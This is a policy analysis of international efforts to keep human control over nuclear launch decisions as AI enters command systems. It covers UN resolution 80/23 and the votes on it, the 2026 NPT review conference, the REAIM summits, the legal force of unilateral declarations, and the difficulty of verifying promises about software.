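The complaint about benefits is accurate. The preamble mentions AI's benefits only for disarmament, such as better ways to verify that a state has dismantled its weapons, and not the more reliable warning that AI might also provide. Switzerland, which voted in favour, similarly said that the text could have better highlighted how AI might help to reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. One of Mexico's own diplomats, Braulio Fausto, acknowledged in November 2026 that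 AI could help to identify threats more accurately, according to Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

An unbalanced preamble is a better reason to abstain than to vote no. Switzerland supported the resolution and abstained only on the preamble paragraph about AI's technical flaws, because it thought the paragraph confused general digital risks with those specific to AI. The four operative paragraphs would not stop a government from using AI to improve its warning system, as long as people kept control of it.

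Few of their allies joined the three Western governments in voting against 80/23. At the same meeting of the Assembly, 45 states voted against the annual resolution supporting the ban treaty. Fifty opposed one called "Reducing nuclear danger", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Most of these states are American allies, and nearly all of them did not vote against 80/23.

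India gave the most detailed reasons for an abstention. Its delegate told the committee on 3 November that decisions to use nuclear weapons "would be taken by humans", words its foreign secretary repeated in Geneva in February 2026. The delegate argued that states needed to discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) further because they did not share an understanding of the concepts. He added that AI might improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

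India is right that the concepts need more work. Even Switzerland thought the text overlooked what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. But in paragraph 3 the Assembly asks governments to do that work by developing "common understandings". India's better argument is about the order, because the Assembly demands control in paragraph 1 and leaves its meaning to later talks.

Other nuclear-armed states spoke about other resolutions in the same debate but did not mention this one. Their remarks still suggest why they did not support it. Pakistan's delegate said that Pakistan would never join the NPT and did not consider itself bound by the conclusions of its review conferences. Paragraph 3 would send the subject to meetings of NPT members as well as to the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan wants to negotiate and has a veto. North Korea's delegate said that no resolution in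 the committee should put his country's right to nuclear weapons up for discussion. Israel explained its votes on at least five other texts, but anything it said about this one might have raised questions about nuclear weapons it has never confirmed having.

A likely reason for China's abstention is that paragraph 1 sets a single standard for all states. In a white paper published four days before the Assembly voted, China said that no measures for reducing nuclear risk can apply to every state. Russia's most likely reasons for not voting in favour are its view that transparency can increase nuclear risks and its dislike of the language of human control, which it considers foreign to law. Both explanations are inferences from the two countries' policies on related subjects.

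### Principle without scrutiny

Critics say, more simply, that nuclear-armed states will affirm human control as long as nobody asks them to account for it. Egypt's delegate said that Mexico had made genuine attempts at compromise and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Egypt also regretted how much ambition the text had lost in the process. Mexico had therefore disappointed some of its supporters without winning over any nuclear-armed state. Mennesson and Harjani found the result unsurprising and linked it to long-standing concerns about regulating how these states use their weapons.

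Supporters of the resolution gave the nuclear-armed states some reason to be wary of it. Iran praised it as a step towards more transparency and accountability about their arsenals. Zimbabwe wanted "real accountability" to the whole international community through the NPT's review conferences. A government that expected other states to use the text to demand such accountability could vote against it without planning to automate its nuclear forces.

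Secrecy about NC3 also has a legitimate purpose, because a government that published which steps it had automated would show an enemy which software to deceive or attack. But the Assembly allowed for this by making the reports voluntary and subject to national security. The resolution also contains no inspections or deadlines, so it would bring little scrutiny. Opponents were more likely worried about what the resolution might lead to, as Britain is about any definition of autonomous weapons.

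Contrary to the critics' explanation, the three Western governments do accept some international texts on the subject. In 2022 they asked the NPT conference to endorse their formula, and in 2024 they accepted it in the outcome document of a REAIM summit. Both times the wording was their own and described what they said they already did. Resolution 80/23, however, was written by governments that reject nuclear weapons altogether, and it asks governments to explain their practice to others. Three of its four operative paragraphs include the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which ties human control to a goal that the nuclear-armed states treat as distant.

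American diplomats were also impatient with UN processes more broadly. Their delegate told the committee on 3 November that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the conduct of China and Russia. The United States voted against a group of experts on verifying disarmament partly because of its cost, but that cannot explain its vote on resolution 80/23, which had no cost.

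### The wider resolutions on military AI

The Assembly has also voted on resolutions about military AI in general, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, the hosts of the first two REAIM summits. Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 invited governments to submit their views, and the replies from Russia, Pakistan and Israel set out much of their policy. Its successor, resolution 80/58, passed at the same meeting as 80/23 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

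The United States supported the 2024 text, but Klare reports that in 2025 its delegation said the new one could lead to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". That objection is to international regulation of AI in general, so it would have applied to the nuclear text whatever the preamble's wording on benefits. The American vote on 80/23 therefore had at least two possible causes, only one of which appears in the joint explanation.

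Britain and France are a clearer comparison because they opposed only the nuclear text, resolution 80/23. Resolution 80/58, on military AI more broadly, led to more follow-up at the UN, including three days of talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes these as the first UN gathering of governments and campaign groups on the subject. Britain and France accepted UN discussion of military AI but objected when the subject was nuclear command. That supports the critics' reading of their vote more than it supports the complaint about benefits.

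### The NPT conference of 2026

Paragraph 3 of the resolution referred to meetings of treaty members. The largest of these, the NPT review conference, was held in New York five months later. Four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had given assurances on human control in national reports or joint papers for these conferences, and China had affirmed it in the Lima sentence, so the five should have been able to agree on a common statement.

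The first draft of the conference's final document referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. It also covered ways to reduce the risks of emerging technologies, including "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces" and interference with command and control. The national promises do not cover these dangers.

Russia objected to the language on human control, although it had made its own promise in its report to the same conference. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that both passages were gone by the fourth revision. A milder reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies replaced them, which was closer to what the Western governments had wanted in New York the previous autumn.

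Russia may not have been the only cause of the deletion. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, shortened the whole document as he looked for consensus. He also cut many other passages from the section on disarmament, including those on no first use, a successor to the last American-Russian arms treaty and the modernisation of arsenals. However, those passages would have asked some nuclear-weapon states to change their policy, while the one on human control would have asked them to repeat it.

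The conference then failed for a different reason. Its last drafts stated that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February, would not accept this, and the conference president did not submit the document for adoption. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to join the fourth revision. If the parties had agreed on Iran, the final document would therefore have omitted human control, and Washington would have accepted it. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome, and the next will meet in 2031.

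### The REAIM summits

Governments had more success with human control at the REAIM summits, which don't require consensus because each state decides for itself whether to endorse the outcome. About sixty states endorsed the document from the Seoul summit of September 2024, which promises human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The drafters added that this promise did not affect the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the document. China declined, though it had endorsed the previous year's text in The Hague.

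The Seoul document shows that states with and without nuclear weapons can accept the same sentence on the subject. It repeated the Western formula almost unchanged, mentioned disarmament briefly and included no request for states to report. Its weakness was that most of the governments that accepted it already agreed. Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to accept wording broader than its own declarations.

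Support fell sharply at the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the outcome text. Britain and France were among them, but the United States and China were not. Without American endorsement, the text could not join the American promise to those of other states, as the Seoul document had, whatever its provisions on nuclear command. The Trump administration had stopped endorsing shared texts on military AI, but it repeated the promise itself three months later in its national report to the NPT conference.

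### The call from the ban treaty's parties

The 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have kept up the demand. They ended their first review conference in New York on 4 December 2026 with a declaration calling on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They warned that AI in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase the risks of the weapons, according to the Associated Press.

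The parties drew attention to early warning, a step that most national promises do not cover. Fausto had raised a related concern a few days earlier, at a campaigners' forum before the conference. He argued that AI could shorten the time for deliberation and carry bias and false information into military decisions. Governments would also have to interpret the behaviour of complex software while trying to work out an adversary's intentions.

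Some supporters of disarmament are uneasy about asking for human control. Zimbabwe voted for resolution 80/23, but its delegate said the vote was not a licence for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons. If a fully informed president ordered a nuclear war, that would satisfy every demand for human control, but the ban treaty's parties consider such a war just as unlawful as one started without human control.

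All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. Britain, France and the United States had said in their explanation of vote the year before that they did not regard the treaty as an effective disarmament measure and that it changed none of their legal obligations. The parties can add to the number of governments asking for human control, since 26 signatories and 46 observers also attended, but the states able to grant that request were absent.

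## What a declaration binds a state to and how it could be checked

A public statement can bind a state in international law without a treaty, a signature or a reply from any other government. The main promises of human control over nuclear weapons are probably not binding in this way, although the British one comes close. Whether governments keep these promises depends more on their internal rules and the consequences of a breach than on the promises' legal status, and a breach has few consequences if nobody can detect it.

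### When a public statement becomes law

In six of the seven years from 1966 to 1972, France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in French Polynesia, about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. Australia and New Zealand sued France in May 1973 at the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. In June the Court ordered France, while the case was pending, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia. France then held two more series of tests.

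In the summer of 1974, French leaders began to say that France would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The President told a press conference in July that the current round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975. A French note to New Zealand in June had included the qualification "in the normal course of events", which left France room to resume testing, but the defence minister agreed that he had not repeated it. Meanwhile, Australia's attorney-general had told the Australian Senate that the French statements gave Australia no legal protection.

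In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object, because France had already bound itself to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests. A declaration is binding if a state makes it publicly and intends to be bound. It can be oral, and the state need not receive anything in return. The Court read the statements of the French President and his ministers as a whole and found that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind.

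*Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgment, points out that the judges chose not to decide whether the tests were illegal. The ruling also let them avoid a further clash with a government that had ignored their order. A court without those problems might be slower to find a binding promise in a series of press statements.

The judges also said that courts should interpret such promises narrowly. France never tested in the atmosphere again, but it resumed underground tests in 1995. When New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests. By the same reasoning, a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons would not cover the software that informs the decision.

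### Applying the rules to three promises

The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, drew on the judgment for its ten *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), which it published with commentaries. The requirements that matter most here are that the declaration is public, the state intends to be bound, the speaker has authority to bind it, and the terms are clear and specific.

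| Requirement | Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | British promise, June 2022 | Joint working paper, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public form | Yes, in two separate records | Yes, in a published strategy | Yes, in a UN document |
| Intent to be bound | Unlikely | Possible | Doubtful |
| Authority | Two heads of state | Defence ministry | Three governments, through their delegations |
| Clear terms | Narrow subject, but no stated conduct | Clear on who is in control | Broad, with "critical" undefined |

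**Public form** is easy to satisfy. The Lima affirmation could still be binding even though the United States and China recorded it separately, because the law prescribes no particular form. The separate records do raise the question of whether it is a pair of unilateral declarations or an agreement. Governments often make agreements that they do not intend to be legally binding, and the Commission is still working out how to tell these from treaties (Forteau, 2025, *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*).

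**Intent to be bound** is the hardest requirement to meet. Biden and Xi "affirmed the need" for human control, which expresses a shared view more than an undertaking. According to the White House, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters it was an agreement, but also a basic principle from which to build. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not," and said the next administration would make its own decisions. A legal obligation would bind the United States whoever was president, so his answer suggests he did not think Biden had created one.

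American law may also have stood in the way of a binding commitment at Lima. A year earlier, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported no sign that either country would accept a binding restriction on its use of AI, and added that American law arguably prevents a president from making one. A Cold War statute bars the government from committing the country to limit its armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with Congress's approval.

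The British wording sounds more like an undertaking, since the government says "we will ensure" human political control "at all times". Yet Britain maintained for many years that a comparable promise, not to use nuclear weapons against most states without them, was only political. In their working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States also say "we will maintain", but they present the promise as existing policy and as something that a conference could endorse. In the same paper, they refer to their "obligations" under the NPT and say that they "honour" their security assurances once given, but they use neither word for human control.

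There is some evidence the other way. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that in November 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the United Nations that the 2022 text was a "commitment" the United States had made with France and Britain. But diplomats use that word for political promises as well as legal ones.

**Authority** counts in favour of treating the Lima affirmation as binding, because heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries by virtue of their office. The Commission accepts that other ministers may bind a state within their own fields, which would probably cover the British defence ministry's promise about nuclear weapons. Later British ministers have repeated that promise, and a series of statements can bind a state even if no single one would.

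Clear terms matter because judges resolve doubts about a promise in favour of the state that made it. The British text identifies its subject and who must stay in control. The joint paper covers more steps but does not specify which of them are "critical". The Lima sentence covers one decision and does not state what either government will do.

The closest legal parallel is the dispute over security assurances. In 1995 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promised, mostly with conditions, not to use nuclear weapons against states without them, to win support for extending the NPT indefinitely. Hood and Cormier (2024), in *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I*, find lawyers divided on whether those promises are legally binding. At the time, the United States and France resisted the idea that they were. France has since said that its own assurance is binding, and China has repeated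 its assurance consistently for decades. Pakistan weakens the case that its own assurance already binds it by proposing to turn it into a legally binding instrument. Its request for negotiations on human control likewise weakens the case that it is already bound on that issue.

Some scholars argue that states without nuclear weapons relied on the 1995 assurances when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the nuclear-weapon states cannot now deny being bound by them. This argument does not apply to promises of human control, because no state gave up anything comparable in return for them.

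Under the Commission's principles, a state may withdraw a binding declaration, but not arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on whether the declaration provides for withdrawal, how far other states have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A government might claim such a change if a rival automated its own launch decisions.

Enforcement would be harder still, because the Court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. France withdrew its general acceptance in January 1974, while the Australian case was pending, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s. Russia and China have never made a general acceptance. Britain has made one, but since 2017 it has excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states also take part.

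### Why a government might keep a promise anyway

A promise can change behaviour without being law if officials turn it into rules for their own staff. The Biden White House gave American agencies such a rule in 2024, but Trump's memorandum revoked it. A requirement for human approval can outlast such a rule if engineers have already built it into equipment, because removing it takes money, testing and time. Daryl Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because governments can change them, according to the Arms Control Association. His objection applies less to a statute, although section 1638 of the American defence act is only a statement of policy.

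Allies give a government another reason to honor its declaration. NATO members that host American nuclear bombs, and Asian allies that rely on American nuclear protection, would share the consequences of an automated mistake. They could demand an explanation in private and make military cooperation harder if they did not like the answer. Russia, China and North Korea have fewer allies with that kind of influence.

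Reputation also matters outside alliances, because a short statement can make later negotiations easier by showing that both sides see the same danger. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". NTI (2021), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits their statement with reassuring allies and signalling a new readiness to negotiate. Two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. But both leaders already wanted better relations, so the statement may have been more a result of the change than a cause. The leaders of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states repeated it in January 2022, and the next month Russia was making nuclear threats over Ukraine.

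In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can show that a threat is serious, and the same logic applies to promises. It can *tie its hands* by making a statement that will harm it later if it does not follow through, for example by angering the public or losing the trust of allies. It can also *sink costs* by giving up resources at the start that it cannot recover whatever it does later. Both make the statement credible because an insincere government would be unwilling to accept the loss.

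Most promises of human control are meant to bind a government by making it suffer if it breaks them, which works only if others learn of the breach. Suppose a government would gain 10 points by secretly automating a step in its warning system and lose 40 if exposed. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected loss is 40*p*, so the government gains from cheating whenever *p* is below 25%. Stronger wording might increase the loss from exposure but would not make exposure more likely.

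An American breach would also be much more likely to become public than a Chinese or Russian one, because American officials testify to Congress, journalists investigate them, and contractors advertise their work. The same declaration therefore constrains the United States more.

A government could avoid part of this problem by paying to physically separate its warning software from its launch equipment and accepting that orders would take longer. A government that planned to automate launches would have little reason to do this. Other states would still need some evidence that the separation had taken place.

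### Three earlier promises

The Soviet Union's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first was a stronger declaration than any on human control. On 15 June 1982 its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read the UN General Assembly a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in which the Soviet Union took on this obligation with immediate effect. Brezhnev hinted that future policy would depend on how other nuclear powers behaved, but he set no formal conditions. The pledge was public, came from the country's leader and used the language of obligation, so it would meet the Commission's requirements better than the Lima sentence does.

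Western governments doubted the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and later evidence gave them some support. After German reunification, officials in Bonn studied East German military records and reported that Warsaw Pact forces had continued to rehearse early nuclear strikes, though historians dispute how closely the exercises matched the real war plans. The Soviet defence minister wrote in 1982 that the pledge would require stricter training and tighter control against unauthorised launches, but foreigners could not see whether either followed. Russia dropped the pledge in its military doctrine of November 1993, and no state took it to court. Russia could have argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed, since the Soviet Union and its conventional superiority in Europe were gone.

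The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 achieved much more. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia added to them in January 1992. The presidents signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments wanted scattered weapons under firm control faster than they could have negotiated a treaty.

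Both sides withdrew thousands of warheads. The American withdrawal was hard to hide because it emptied storage sites in allied countries, and hard to reverse because those countries would have had to take the weapons back. Foreigners could not watch Russia dismantle its warheads, and its cuts are still in dispute. American officials have said that Russia did not keep all its promises, while Russia has said that it made deep cuts.

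The 1994 detargeting agreement is the nearest precedent for a promise about software. That January, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop routinely aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries by the end of May. Britain made a similar arrangement with Russia. Compliance mostly meant changing the target data stored in computers. Clinton then repeatedly told Americans that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children.

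Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who had publicised Perimeter, objected that crews could restore the wartime targets within seconds and that neither side could check the other's settings. The agreement may still have had some value, because an American missile launched by accident would have been more likely to fall into the sea. But it gave a president no extra time in a crisis and no evidence of what the other side had done. A promise that a person will assess each missile warning would be weak in the same way if an operator can switch the system to automatic.

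Signing a document does not solve the problem of trust either. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine assurances about its security. Ukraine relied on them and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia attacked it anyway. The Arms Control Association's *Negative Security Assurances After Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine* discusses whether such assurances still mean anything.

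### Why software is hard to inspect

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and used satellites to monitor silos between inspections. The treaty expired in February 2026.

A command centre where officers assess every warning can look exactly like one where they do not, because the difference may be a setting that an operator can change in a moment. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the programs, which would show a rival how to deceive or attack them. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow that.

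Technical tools would help only a little. Inspectors could use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, to check whether the file has changed since their last visit. The fingerprint would not show whether the computer uses that file when they are away, or how a machine-learning model would respond to a signal unlike those in its training data. Even the model's developers may not know how it would respond.

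Procedures are just as hard to judge. Inspectors could read a manual that requires an officer to check each alarm and could watch a crew do so in a drill, but the crew would be more careful while being watched. On an ordinary night, after the software had classified hundreds of alarms correctly, the same officer might approve its assessment without looking at the radar data.

China and the United States define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently, so they do not agree on what there is to inspect. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software and applications used in command systems. The American definition covers much more infrastructure, including the parts that support planning and decisions. The two governments could therefore exchange honest reports on AI in NC3 that describe different things.

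Outsiders can check laws, budgets, contracts, the number of officers on a shift and testimony to legislators more easily than they can check software. None of these proves that a state is keeping its promise, but several together can make automation harder to hide. If a government cut the staff of its warning centre by two-thirds, for example, other states would have good reason to ask who was assessing the alarms.

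### Shared definitions and exchanged procedures

Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising and to clarify how human oversight would apply to different nuclear functions. They recommend starting with modest goals that governments can reach soon. One possible forum is Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, a series of working groups that the United States started and that includes states with and without nuclear weapons.

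The five recognised nuclear-weapon states published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, under Chinese leadership. The glossary did not limit any weapon, but it shows that they can agree on language even when they agree on little else. A joint definition of "human control" would be more useful with examples. The five could say whether a warning may go straight from a model to a leader's emergency conference, or whether software may rank nuclear options without an officer's review.

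Governments could go further by exchanging descriptions of their procedures, including which steps require a person, how many people must agree and what happens if the software fails, without revealing any code. A government could give a false account, but it would have to keep that account consistent with its exercises, its public statements and what foreign intelligence services learned. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts that also represents other states. Russia and China would probably accept a private exchange more readily, and Britain, France and the United States voted against a UN text that asked only for voluntary reports.

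In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union made a modest legal agreement on procedures. Each undertook to notify the other of certain incidents, and to maintain and improve its arrangements against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use "as it deems necessary", a phrase that let each side judge its own compliance. A similar agreement on AI would be easy to write and would give officials a legal reason to raise a concern, but it would not prove that a state had kept a person monitoring warnings of attack.

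### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own nuclear systems for ways someone might use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. In the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), five organisations called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, including through such reviews. The signatories include a former head of India's nuclear forces, a former chief of Pakistan's army and Chinese scholars. They stress that the measures need no negotiation, treaty or verification.

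The United States has held such reviews before. In 1990 it set up a commission under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, to examine the safeguards on its nuclear weapons. The commission's work led to new coded controls on missile submarines, whose crews had been able to launch without a code from outside. Congress ordered another review three decades later.

Reviewers could examine the use of AI at each step from warning to launch and ask what would happen if the software were wrong, an enemy had corrupted its data, or the officer did not understand its output. They could also feed false alarms into a copy of the system and count how often crews caught them. This would test automation bias directly with the right officers and equipment, which no outside experiment can do.

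Other states would learn at most that a review had taken place, which makes the idea acceptable but is also its weakness. A government could also ignore the findings, or conclude that people were the unreliable part and automate more. But every nuclear-armed state already wants to prevent accidental use of its own weapons, so the reviews do not depend on trust between rivals. They are the most promising of these proposals for the near future.

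The signatories also asked the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to issue a joint statement around the time of the 2026 NPT conference supporting fail-safe measures. The statement alone would be another promise, and it would be worth more if each government then announced when it had completed a review and who had conducted it.

### A treaty

Participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), now known as the Rome Declaration, at a papal estate near Rome in July 2026. They say that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. They call for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, so that people keep meaningful control. They also support fail-safe reviews and longer decision times.

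A treaty would settle several of the legal doubts, because its parties would clearly intend to be bound, a new government would inherit the obligation, and many countries would have to change their domestic law to match. According to a paper by the International Law Commission, states usually rely on unilateral declarations when they could not or did not want to negotiate a treaty. That description fits the promises of human control well.

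The proposed wording is too vague to do all this. "Reckless" implies that some integration would be acceptable, but the declaration does not specify which. A government could test any system and then call its integration careful. "Meaningful human control" has caused years of dispute over conventional weapons, and there is little reason to expect quicker agreement on nuclear ones.

A treaty that banned only automated launch decisions would be much clearer. Most nuclear-armed states have already promised not to automate these decisions, so the treaty would require little change from them, though North Korea and perhaps Russia might have to explain existing arrangements. To join, the United States would still need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a law passed by Congress. The United States and Russia also resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, so an early start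 is unlikely.

Without inspections, a state could also violate a treaty in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but had no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret biological weapons programme until the end of the Cold War. A treaty on AI would have the same problem, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory. Still, the convention gave other governments a legal basis for confronting the Soviet Union, and few governments now openly defend biological weapons.

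### Is it better to stay vague?

Some vagueness can help deterrence. An enemy that knows which officers must approve a launch may try to kill them or cut their communications. It has less reason to try if it suspects that retaliation would follow automatically. Leaders have long kept other parts of nuclear policy unclear for similar reasons. France, for example, does not fully define the vital interests its weapons protect.

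That argument justifies secrecy about names, places and communication links, but not about whether a person decides. A government can promise that people will always make the decision and still hide who they are and how many could take over. Uncertainty about automation also gives a rival that fears a mistaken launch more reason to keep its own missiles ready or to strike first in a crisis. Secret automation does not deter attacks either, so the Perimeter system, which the Soviet Union kept hidden in the 1980s, could not discourage an American attack on the Soviet leadership.

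Vagueness can also help governments agree. In September 2024 China did not sign the Seoul summit text, which called for human control over "all actions" concerning nuclear use (Fortune, 2024). Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted the narrower sentence, which left "human control" undefined. Demanding definitions might have ended the talks, and Sullivan argued that it was necessary to start somewhere.

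He was probably right about the first step. But loose wording is useful mainly if governments make it more precise later, and in the two years since Lima neither government has published a definition. If each privately interprets the sentence to suit its own system, both may feel safer than they should. They would discover the difference when one of them had to judge whether a sudden alert on the other side came from a leader's decision or from software that nobody had checked.
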